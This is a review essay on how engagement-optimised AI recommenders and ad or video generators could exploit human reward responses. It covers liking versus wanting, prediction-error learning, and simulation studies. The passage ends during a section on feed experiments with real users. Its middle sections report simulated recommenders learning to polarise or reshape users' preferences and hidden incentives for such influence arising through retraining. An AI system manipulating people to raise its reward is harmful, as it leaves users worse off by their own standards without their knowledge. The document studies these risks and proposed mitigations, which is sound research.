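# How AI systems optimised for engagement could exploit human reward responses, and the evidence that they do

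## Engagement, reward and manipulation: the ideas needed

Engagement optimisation means training or tuning a system so that people use it more. Companies measure engagement in clicks, watch time, replies, session length and return visits, and they optimise for it in social media feeds, streaming homepages, advertisements and notifications. A system rewarded for use will drift towards whatever increases use. That includes content people are glad to have found, but it may also include content that keeps them going after they meant to stop. The question is whether such a system could find and exploit the responses that make people continue against their own judgement, even if nobody at the company asked for that.

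### From a click to a ranking

A recommender system is software that selects and orders existing content for each user. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide from a working group of recommender specialists, describes the usual pipeline. The platform removes items that break its rules, picks a manageable set of candidates from what may be billions, scores each candidate, and then adjusts the order slightly, for instance to stop one source from filling the screen.

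The scoring is where engagement comes in. The documentation that X (2026) published with the code of its "For You" feed spells out the arithmetic. A transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, takes in the user's past likes, replies and shares. For each candidate post it then outputs the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering, following the author, muting, blocking and reporting. The score is a weighted sum:

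$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 5. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.15. A post with a 4% chance of a like but a 3% chance of a reply, perhaps because it annoys people, scores 0.19 and ranks higher. This can happen without anyone writing a rule that favours annoying posts. X states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the ranking, so the model learns from past replies which posts draw them.

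The real weights matter a great deal, but outsiders may not have them. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI on the January 2026 release, noted that the weights and the final trained model appeared to be missing. X added a small pre-trained model in May.

Before releasing a new version to everyone, engineers usually run an A/B test, which compares a random group of users given the new version with another group left on the old one. *GenPage* (2026), on a model that assembles Netflix homepages, reports that all five variants beat the existing system on the "core user engagement metric we use for launch decisions". The company keeps the versions that raise the metric, whatever the reason, and users' reactions to them train the next version. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out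 that this outer loop of testing, retraining and tuning might push a product towards manipulative long-run strategies even when each model inside it only predicts the next click.

### From a click to new content

A generator, which makes new content instead of selecting existing content, can also learn from clicks. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained AdLlama, a Meta language model that rewrites advertisers' copy. They paired texts from old ads in which the advertiser had varied the text but kept the picture, title and audience the same. In each pair, they treated the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks per view) as the preferred one. They then used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that can score any ad text, including text no user has seen.

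The team then trained AdLlama with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes outputs more likely if they earn a higher numerical reward. In each round, AdLlama wrote ads and the reward model scored them. The team subtracted a penalty for straying too far from the original model, and another for length because the ads otherwise tended to be too long.

In a ten-week A/B test in 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers, those using AdLlama, a model trained on clicks, got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those using a model trained only to imitate good ads. The effect is modest, but it comes from real users and isolates what training on clicks adds. The test does not show whether the people who clicked were glad they did. Clicks are also only a proxy for what advertisers want. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train on purchases, but purchases are too rare to give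 a steady signal.

Video is now optimised in much the same way. In *AgenticGen*, Bu, Song and colleagues (2026) attached twelve generated videos to each product on TikTok and showed them to users at random. They counted only videos with at least 1,000 views, and used the best and worst performers as a training pair. Training on this feedback raised click-through by 2.72% and the conversion rate by 2.63% over the same system without it. The rise in conversions suggests that not all the extra clicks came from clickbait. Because clickbait can still do well with users, Bu and colleagues also trained a second reward model on human judgements of quality to catch it.

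### Use as a stand-in for value

Optimising for engagement treats use as a sign of value. Engagement data are plentiful and easy to collect, while survey answers are scarce. The assumption is often sensible, since people tend to watch what they enjoy, but it fails when they act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the situation to a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host takes the empty bowl as a request for more and refills it, although the guest had been hoping to eat better.

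In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user has two parts. The reflective part gets value $v_t$ from item $t$, with diminishing returns as the session goes on. The impulsive part gets a separate value $u_t$ from the same item, and can keep the user in the session after the reflective part would have left. Without the impulsive part, the user turns up only if the average item is worth at least as much as the other things they could be doing, so a long session is a fair sign of a satisfied user. With it, session length also depends on the content's "moreishness", which can be high when $v_t$ is low. A platform that looks only at session length therefore cannot tell whether a long session comes from satisfaction or moreishness.

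Platforms' inferences about what interests their users can be inaccurate, even by their own measurements. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. When the company's earlier rules of thumb marked a video as a true interest, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time.

Engagement can be measured in several ways, and the measures can change by different amounts. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) reports an A/B test of a new watch-time predictor in which videos per session rose 9.26%, from 28.52 to 31.16, while likes rose 0.10% and total viewing time did not change. Nothing in these results suggests harm (quick skips and dislikes fell), but a manager could report a large gain in engagement or none, depending on the measure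 chosen.

People sometimes engage more with content they dislike. Moehring and colleagues quote a 2018 note in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the platform's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) distinguishes revealed preferences from considered preferences. Revealed preferences are the choices people make among the options they happen to notice. Considered preferences are the choices they would make if they were well informed, had better options and had enough self-control. A product harms people by their own standards when it leaves them worse off according to their considered preferences, regardless of what they click on.

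Engagement data still have some value. Moehring and colleagues would keep using them, but would give more weight to deliberate signals, such as survey answers and settings that users choose, and less to reflexive ones.

### Liking and wanting

Psychology has a more detailed account of how someone can keep seeking a thing they do not much value. A reward response is how a person and their brain react to something rewarding, and it has parts that people do not distinguish in ordinary speech. Liking is the pleasure of the experience, wanting is the drive to seek or continue it, and learning adjusts what the person expects next time.

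Until the late 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that liking and wanting were the same thing and that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, was responsible for it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he believed this too. Experiments on rats changed his mind. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so an experimenter can judge liking from the face without the animal having to seek out a reward. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they licked their lips as normal when experimenters put a sweet solution straight into their mouths.

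Wanting can also increase without liking. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without making them like it more. In another experiment, researchers stimulated rats' amygdala, which recruits the same wanting circuitry, whenever the rats encountered a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Normal rats avoid such a rod after touching it once or twice, but these rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

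Evidence from people also suggests that wanting a reward is distinct from liking it, though this evidence is less dramatic. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it. Up to 45% of Parkinson's patients on medicines that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which in some cases become compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more but liked it about as much as before.

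Dopamine has much more to do with wanting than with pleasure, so it is wrong to claim, as people often do, that dopamine is pleasure and that a notification delivers a pleasant "hit" of it. Wanting brings people back, so a company that measures return visits can see that metric rise with wanting while liking stays flat.

It is less clear how often wanting and liking separate in ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, from 2025, accepts the experiments but treats them as departures from a norm in which people want things because they are rewarding. On that view, wanting and liking separate mostly when something artificially interferes with the dopamine system, as stimulant drugs do. Robinson and Berridge also developed their theory to explain drug addiction. They now think it extends to some people with behavioural addictions such as gambling,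 where brain imaging shows a similar over-reaction to cues, and they stress that individuals differ greatly in vulnerability. These findings are weak grounds for conclusions about phone users in general.

### Learning from surprise

The learning part of the response has a simple standard form. Let $V$ be the reward a person or animal expects, $r$ the reward that arrives, and $\alpha$ a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each experience,

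$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The bracket, received minus expected, is the reward prediction error. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, a 2026 study of monkeys, uses this rule with $V$ starting at 0 and a large reward set to 1. With those values and an illustrative $\alpha$ of 0.5, the first large reward is completely unexpected, so the error is 1 − 0 = 1 and $V$ rises to 0.5. The second is the same size, but the error is only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and $V$ rises to 0.75. If the next reward is a small one worth 0.2, as it was for one of the monkeys, the error is 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.55, and $V$ falls even though the animal received a reward.

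Many dopamine neurons follow this pattern. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the 1997 paper in which Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued this. In macaques, 55 to 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, fired less when an expected reward did not come, and did not change their firing at a fully expected reward. The last result is another problem for the pleasure theory, since an expected treat presumably still tastes good.

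Later experiments found that triggering these neurons in rats was enough to cause learning that would not otherwise have happened. But dopamine also supports learning that involves no reward, and Dudhabhate and Costa think researchers will either greatly improve the standard model or abandon it. The model remains a good first approximation for the pathway from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, which features in most of the work on wanting.

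Under this rule, $V$ approaches $r$ and the error shrinks to zero if every reward is the same, but errors continue if rewards vary unpredictably. Robinson and Berridge report that rats find a cue more attractive when it predicts a reward half the time than when it predicts one every time. A feed with an occasional wonderful post has a somewhat similar structure, but feeds had it before they were optimised, and a result in rats does not measure how people respond to scrolling. Designers also use suspense directly. *PushGen* (2025) describes push notifications that a language model writes and a click-trained reward model selects, and reports that the share built on a "suspense twist hook" rose from 6% to 11.8%. The engineers were deliberately widening the range of styles, so the reward model alone did not produce this increase, but it had more suspenseful notifications to select from.

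There is better evidence for the more basic claim that people on social media learn from reward. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, took a model of how laboratory rats adjust their lever-pressing to earn food and fitted it to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users, with likes in place of food. If users learn from reward, they should post again sooner after a post that gets more likes than the posts just before it.

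The study compared seven models, first on 1,138 of the users and then, with the analysis fixed in advance, on the other 1,558. Models that combined reward learning with habit, the tendency to repeat recent behaviour regardless of reward, fitted best in both groups. The most frequent posters showed more signs of habit. The data come from real behaviour on a platform, but the likes came from other users and no experimenter varied them. The results show a response that a system could exploit, but not whether any system does.

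### Superstimuli

Evolution shaped reward responses around the things that were available at the time. A superstimulus is an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural things the response evolved or was trained for. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the modern study of animal behaviour, described in *The Study of Instinct* (1951) how an oystercatcher, a shorebird, would try to brood a giant artificial egg rather than its own. Presumably a rule like "prefer the bigger egg" did no harm while real eggs varied little in size.

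Turner and colleagues discuss a related idea, evolutionary mismatch. A preference for rewards that take little effort may once have saved energy, but it becomes a weakness where people can give approval with one tap and get it with almost no effort. This is a hypothesis about why likes work so well, and Turner and colleagues did not test it with their data.

The concept applies differently to recommenders and generators. A recommender can do no better than the most effective item in its stock, which a person had to think of making. A generator with a reward model can keep changing its output in whatever way raises the score, even beyond anything a person would have made. Experiments are needed to show whether it would find something like the giant eggs or only slightly better advertisements.

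### What counts as manipulation

Nearly every product influences its users, so influence alone is not a reason to object to one. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, usually without the person noticing. Philosophers have several competing accounts of it. Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which a case can be more or less manipulative, instead of choosing between these accounts. One of their examples is a recommender that steers viewers into a long video series because people who have already watched for hours are reluctant to quit.

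The incentive axis concerns whether changing the person raises the system's reward in training. It does here, because people who are reluctant to quit watch more. Formally, a causal path runs from the system's action through the person's state to the system's reward. The incentive grows with the time horizon, because a sequence of recommendations might get someone addicted but a single one can't. A system can also fail to act on an incentive if it has too little data or capacity.

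Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves an objective. They make no claim about consciousness. One possible test is whether the system changes tactics to keep its influence when circumstances change. A recommender that queued up the series once, during random exploration, would fail that test.

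Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. For example, a viewer knows that a program picked the next episode but probably does not know why it picked that one. Carroll and colleagues suspect that covertness is necessary for manipulation, because people who see the influence and do not assent to it are being coerced instead.

Harm is the hardest axis to define. The natural test is whether the person would have been better off without the system's action, but the result depends on what would have happened instead. Comparing a feed with one in date order, a competitor's feed or no feed at all gives different results, and people's tastes change even without the system's influence.

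Persuasion by argument gives people reasons or evidence that they can examine and reject, and they generally know that someone is trying to change their mind. Exploiting a reward response gives them no reasons or evidence to examine, and a person can judge a feed to be worthless and still pick up the phone to check it.

### The chain from incentive to harm

For an engagement-optimised system to exploit people's reward responses, four things have to hold together:

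1. The system has an incentive, because its reward goes up when people continue against their own judgement.
2. It is able to find the weakness, with enough data, freedom of action and optimisation to discover what works on whom.
3. What it finds has an effect on real people, and not just on a simulated user or a reward model.
4. Those people are worse off by their own lights.

Each link can fail even if the others hold. A simulation can show that a learning system finds a weakness its programmers built into artificial users, but this is weak evidence that real users have it. An A/B test can show that real people click more, as AdLlama's did, but not whether they regret it. Clicks cannot measure harm. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people directly, for instance how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and whether they approve of a change in themselves once it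 has happened. They add that a platform may have a conflict of interest over the answers.

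## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

Most research on the first two links, the incentive and the ability to act on it, uses simulated users, because deliberately shifting real people's preferences would raise ethical problems. Researchers also cannot directly observe whether a real person's preferences have changed, whereas in a simulation the programmer knows what every user likes at every step.

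### Why changing a user can pay

An invented user clicks moderate items with probability 0.5 and outrage clips with probability 0.4. After seeing three outrage clips, the user acquires a taste for them and clicks them with probability 0.8. A short-sighted recommender maximises the chance of the next click, so it always shows moderate items and gets 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 expected clicks over ten rounds. A far-sighted recommender maximises total clicks over the ten rounds, so it shows only outrage clips. It gets 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 expected clicks from the first three clips and 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 from the other seven, for a total of 6.8.

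The far-sighted policy falls 0.3 clicks behind over the first three rounds, catches up in the fourth, and gains another 0.3 in every round after that. Training for long-run engagement therefore rewards the system for changing this user. Reinforcement learning usually sets how far ahead a system looks with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$. If the session never ended, showing outrage would be the better policy for any $\gamma$ above about 0.63.

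### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) named and formally defined this behaviour in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. User tampering is when a recommender changes its users to make them easier to engage later.

The definition is based on a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the system's choices, the things those choices affect, and the reward. In the simplest diagram, the recommender receives a state, a record of what it recently showed and what the user clicked. Its next recommendation changes the state, and that change determines the reward. This diagram leaves out the user's mind. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because he saw friends in the photos. The system has identical records of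 them, but Alice is more likely to click an article about federal politics next.

The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for the user's real interests, with an arrow from it to later clicks. It also needs an arrow into it from the recommendation, because what people read can change what interests them. This creates a second route to reward:

$$\text{recommendation} \rightarrow \text{user's interests} \rightarrow \text{later clicks} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

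Designers want the system to earn clicks by showing people things they already like, but it gets the same reward for clicks it earns by changing what they like. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by influencing users' interests, which are hidden from it. The system "exploits" tampering if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations could not affect interests. It is hard to see how anyone could make this comparison outside a simulation.

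To find out whether a standard algorithm would take the second route, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender receives a reward of 1 for every click. Each of the five simulated users has a click probability for each source. The "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing posts and 0.1 for the others, and the centrist starts at 0.4 for centrist posts and 0.2 for the others. When a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, their click probability for their own side is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the probability cannot exceed 0.75. This rule crudely models a finding from field research that exposure to opposing views on social media can harden people's politics.

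The recommender used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

This is the prediction-error rule from the dopamine research plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. A post that gets no click can therefore still gain value from the state it leads to. Kasirzadeh and Evans set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.999. They used the basic form of Q-learning rather than the neural-network form common in industry research, because the basic form provably converges towards the best policy.

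With left-wing users, the trained recommender showed centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which let it identify their politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked but which made them more partisan. It then showed left-wing posts for the rest of the session, which the users now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it did much the same with partisan users who were not included in its training. It showed centrist posts to the centrist user, whom the polarisation rule did not affect.

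Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned about as much reward as the trained recommender. They find this worrying because retraining kept producing the tampering policy even though a similarly rewarding alternative existed. The result also suggests that tampering gained the recommender very little. The comparison is imperfect, however, because ten random posts will include about three from the opposing side, which also polarise the user.

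Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the fixes AI safety researchers had already proposed for reward tampering, in which a system alters the function that computes its own reward, do not carry over to recommenders that change their users. The recommender's reward function stays the same, since a click is worth 1 both before and after the user changes. The environment responds differently to the system's actions, because the user now clicks on different things.

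Most of the fixes try to remove the system's incentive to influence its own beliefs about the true reward. They assume that the hidden quantity the system might tamper with has no effect on the states it sees next. In a recommender, the hidden quantity is the user's interests and the states are records of the user's clicks. If interests had no effect on clicks, the recommender would have nothing to learn from.

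In principle, a designer could remove the incentive to tamper with a user's interests by modelling those interests at the start and rewarding the system for what that original user would have clicked. But someone who later took up politics of their own accord would keep getting a feed based on their old interests. To avoid that, the designer has to separate the changes the feed causes from those that would have happened anyway.

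### Estimating and penalising induced shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes forecasting, before deployment, how a new recommender would change its users.

The forecast uses platforms' existing logs of the lists of items they showed and the items people chose. The team trains a transformer to infer a user's current preferences from this history, and judges the inference by how well it predicts the next choice. To test a new recommender, they have it show a list to the modelled user, sample that user's choice, add both to the history, and repeat. They use many such runs to predict how the tastes of a whole population would drift. The method has to assume a rule for how preferences turn into choices, but moderate errors in that rule had little effect in their tests.

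Whether a drift is objectionable depends on the comparison. Ideally, one would compare it with how people's preferences would develop if they could take in all the available content and had full control over their own development. Since no such data exist, the team uses two stand-ins. One is the user's initial preferences, $u_0$. The other is the "natural" shift, meaning the preferences $u_t^{\text{random}}$ that the user would have developed with a feed of random items. They then train the recommender to choose items that score well by all three standards at once:

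$$x_t^\top u_t + x_t^\top u_0 + x_t^\top u_t^{\text{random}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user picks and $u_t$ is the user's actual preferences at time $t$. An ordinary engagement objective has only the first term, so a recommender that completely changed someone's tastes would still score well if that person stayed engaged.

In the experiment, each user's preferences are a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Their choices are more predictable when their preferences lie in either of two regions of the circle, so a recommender gets more engagement by shifting preferences there. The scores below are cumulative values over a session, averaged across 1,000 simulated sessions.

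| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, from items its users would have valued at slightly below zero before their preferences changed. The penalty reversed this pattern. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30% and leaves the penalised system with less engagement than the short-sighted one.

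For these figures the team trained directly on the true simulated users, which no platform could do safely with real people. They therefore trained again using only the model learned from logs, then tested the result on the true simulated users. The penalty still worked, and the three values summed to 15.52 with it and 3.36 without it. But the learned model estimated the unpenalised system's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It ranked the two systems correctly, but a platform that relied on it to detect the problem would have underestimated how bad it was.

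The random feed is also a debatable standard. It changed the simulated users too, in the opposite direction from the engagement-driven recommenders, and it is not obvious why anyone should prefer that change. The penalty would also apply to a recommender that introduced someone to a subject they came to love. Carroll and colleagues accept this for the sake of caution.

### How retraining can reward influence

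*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why the simpler answer of keeping recommenders short-sighted might not be enough. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present when a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden when the learner does not act on it. A recommender that learns only from the next click has a hidden incentive to change its users, but other parts of the training process can cause it to act on that incentive.

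The main example is population-based training, which trains many copies of a system side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to the training settings. Every copy remains short-sighted, but one that happens to change its environment in a way that improves its results will score better by the end of the interval, so it is kept and duplicated. Selection can therefore favour long-term strategies that each copy's own training would not encourage.

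Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point next round. A learner that optimises only its immediate reward should always defect, and simple learners nearly always did. With population-based training and large populations, they often cooperated. Q-learning with $\gamma$ set to 0 kept cooperating most of the time in three of five runs, even without any selection between learners. Its consecutive moves tended to be the same, so cooperation appeared to earn the reward that the previous cooperation had produced.

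The researchers then simulated a news site whose recommender learns only to predict which article a user will click. By design, users become more interested in whatever kind of article appears at the top, and they visit more often if they like what they see. Population-based training with 20 copies made the predictions improve faster. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the make-up of the audience change faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so a trial with a weak model could have given false reassurance.

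The team tried to fix this by rotating the copies between separate environments so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked well in the game but failed in the news simulation.

A/B testing is loosely equivalent to this outer loop. If the same people stay on the same version for weeks, its results include any increase in engagement that came from changing those people. Selection is probably much weaker than in population-based training, because each test is slow and engineers choose the candidates.

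### When better data leave users worse off

A platform might also exploit people without changing their tastes, if it knows better than they do what will disappoint them. In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), the economists Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues work out when this would happen. The journal version, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), has the same main results.

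In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time and sets the price. A good product is worth 1 to the user and a bad one is worth 0. The user learns by experience, because good products never disappoint and bad ones eventually do. Some bad products are "glossy" and do not disappoint until the gloss wears off. The user knows that glossy products exist, but not which ones. Each day without a disappointment therefore raises the user's estimate of the product's value, and the platform charges exactly that estimate.

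Suppose the user thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad, half of all bad products are glossy, and the gloss never wears off. After a long time without disappointment, the user can rule out only the bad products without gloss, which had a probability of 0.25. The user's estimate that the product is good rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.75 ≈ 0.67. If the product is one of the glossy bad ones, the user pays 0.67 for something worthless.

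At first the platform knows no more than the user, so it offers whichever product the user rates highest until it disappoints, then moves on to the next. The platform then gets data on similar users, which reveal which products start out glossy. All of these are bad, so the platform could steer the user away from them. It does so if gloss wears off quickly, because disappointment would soon end sales, and in that case the data make users better off. If gloss lasts, the platform raises its profit by pushing glossy products, sometimes ahead of products the user rates more highly, and this lowers the user's expected welfare.

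The combined welfare of the two sides also falls. A price only moves money from one side to the other, so this fall must come from the user ending up with worse products. That matters when applying the model to free services such as feeds.

A bigger catalogue makes matters worse if gloss lasts, the user's initial estimates are close together, and the catalogue is already large enough. The platform then has more glossy products to choose from, and the user has little reason to prefer the alternatives.

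The result depends on the assumption that users do not realise the platform knows which products are glossy. If they did, they could treat any offer other than their highest-rated product as a sign of manipulation, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that the platform could not then use its data. They think most people do not understand what platforms can infer about them, but they leave open whether people would eventually realise this. The model also covers only mistaken beliefs, so it does not explain why someone would keep scrolling through a feed they know is worthless.

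### Users built to be changeable

In all three recommender simulations, the researchers wrote the users' weakness into the code. Kasirzadeh and Evans added the polarisation rule, Krueger and colleagues stress that their users' interests shift by construction, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would manipulate preferences. The results are weak evidence about real people, but they show that a recommender can learn to exploit such a weakness through ordinary training, without being told to. The centrist in the political simulation is a helpful control, because the recommender left alone the one kind of user it could not change. Similar doubts apply to results from language models trained on simulated users.

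The political simulation also assumes that users stay for all 30 posts, however many they dislike, whereas real people can close the app. In the ten-round example, if each of the first three outrage clips had more than a roughly 11% chance of making the user quit for good, the far-sighted plan would get fewer clicks than showing moderate items throughout. Whether a recommender would get more clicks by changing real users therefore depends on how quickly their tastes change and how many of them leave first. The simulations assume values for both and do not measure them.

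Learning to change users could be harder or easier on a real platform than in the simulation. The Q-learning recommender had three sources to choose from and tracked six numbers per user, so it could try the useful sequences many times. A platform with millions of items cannot do this with any one person. But real people presumably have more than one weakness, including some that no programmer would think to build into a simulation.

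### Reinforcement learning on real platforms

Platforms use reinforcement learning to increase long-run engagement. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one of several YouTube components that propose videos. It chooses among millions of videos to maximise the cumulative reward from clicks and watch time. In live tests, it changed watch time by less than one per cent, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

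The way this system learns probably limits the multi-step strategies it can find. It cannot experiment freely on users, so it learns from logs of what earlier recommenders showed. An exact correction for the difference between the old policies and the new one would take the ratio of their probabilities of choosing each video and multiply these ratios over the current step and all later ones. That product can become very unstable, so Chen and colleagues keep only the ratio for the current step. A video therefore gets credit for what happened next under the old recommenders. A strategy such as "three outrage clips, then more outrage" would get full credit only if those recommenders had often happened to show that sequence.

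Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, fully launched a recommender trained to shorten the time until people open the app again (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*). The system's discount factor is 0.95 per session, so the gap after a session twenty visits away still counts for more than a third of its full value. In simulations, recommenders with this kind of objective can learn to change their users.

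However, the system has little freedom to act on it. Eight other models predict how a user will respond to each video, for example by watching to the end, liking or commenting. The reinforcement learner sets only the weights on those predictions, and the user is shown the six videos with the highest weighted totals. It might learn that giving more weight to predicted comments brings a certain kind of user back sooner, but it cannot choose a particular video to show next.

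In a live test lasting more than 100 days, users on the new system opened the app 0.45% more often than users on a more conventional method for tuning the same weights. Daily users rose by 0.2% and next-day retention by 0.053%. Cai and colleagues call this substantial for a platform of that size, where even a 0.01% change in retention is statistically significant. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) reports similarly small gains from a live test on a large video platform, with next-day retention up by at most 0.015% overall and 0.069% among less active users. These gains are over systems that engineers had already optimised, so they do not measure the total effect of optimisation on users.

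Reinforcement learning has not simply replaced other methods since then. *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for moving existing recommenders to session-level reinforcement learning, describes the switch as costly and risky. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, say that two industrial systems trained with reinforcement learning, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to agree with an existing ranking model rather than to optimise long-term reward.

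Matveev and colleagues' music recommender looks ahead. It keeps the probability ratios for several later steps, and can also simulate a listener's future responses and choose the track with the highest predicted long-run return. If the simulated listener's tastes shifted realistically, this kind of search could find plans that exploit the shift. So far, they have tested the recommender only on recorded data.

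Pinterest optimises for longer-term engagement without using reinforcement learning. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that precedes a lasting increase in use. They studied people active on at most one day a week, about 4% of whom then became active on at least three days a week for two weeks. One of the best predictors of this change was what Pinterest calls a "rabbit hole", in which someone opens an image and then moves on to related ones. People also returned about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions longer than 20 minutes than after shorter ones, though Wang and colleagues point out that this is a correlation.

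The company now trains its ranking models to favour images that lead to such sessions, and uses the method in its home feed, search and notifications. Wang and colleagues report that the method improved engagement and retention in live tests. An ordinary prediction model can therefore acquire a long-run incentive through the label it learns to predict. In the ten-round example, a label that counted all later clicks in the session would make an outrage clip look valuable, provided the logs contained enough runs of such clips. Pinterest's rewards are less crude. They count saves, downloads and screenshots, which suggest some deliberate interest, and penalise images that people open and abandon within a second.

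Evidence from deployed systems shows that the incentive exists outside simulations and that companies can act on it with measurable, usually small, effects. It does not show whether any of these systems tampers with its users. A 0.45% rise in how often people open an app could mean that they are finding better videos or that they have become easier to draw back. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. App opens and return rates cannot settle this, but experiments that give real users different feeds and then question them come closer.

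## Engagement-ranked feeds tested on real users

Researchers can test a ranked feed on real people by comparing it with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows. People often confuse three findings from this work: that ranking increases use, that it promotes content users do not endorse, and that it changes the users themselves. Each needs separate evidence, because a feed could increase use by showing people better posts, and it could show them many posts they dislike without changing their opinions.

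### Ranking raises use

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to move a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there than users who kept the default algorithm. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that people also spent more time with the ranked feed in Twitter's internal A/B tests.

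On both Facebook and Instagram, the chronological feed contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed, although on Facebook it contained less uncivil language. People who spent less time on the chronological feed may have been escaping a compulsion, or may just have found it worse.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, run without the platform's help. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. The team paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment tested turning the algorithm on as well as off.

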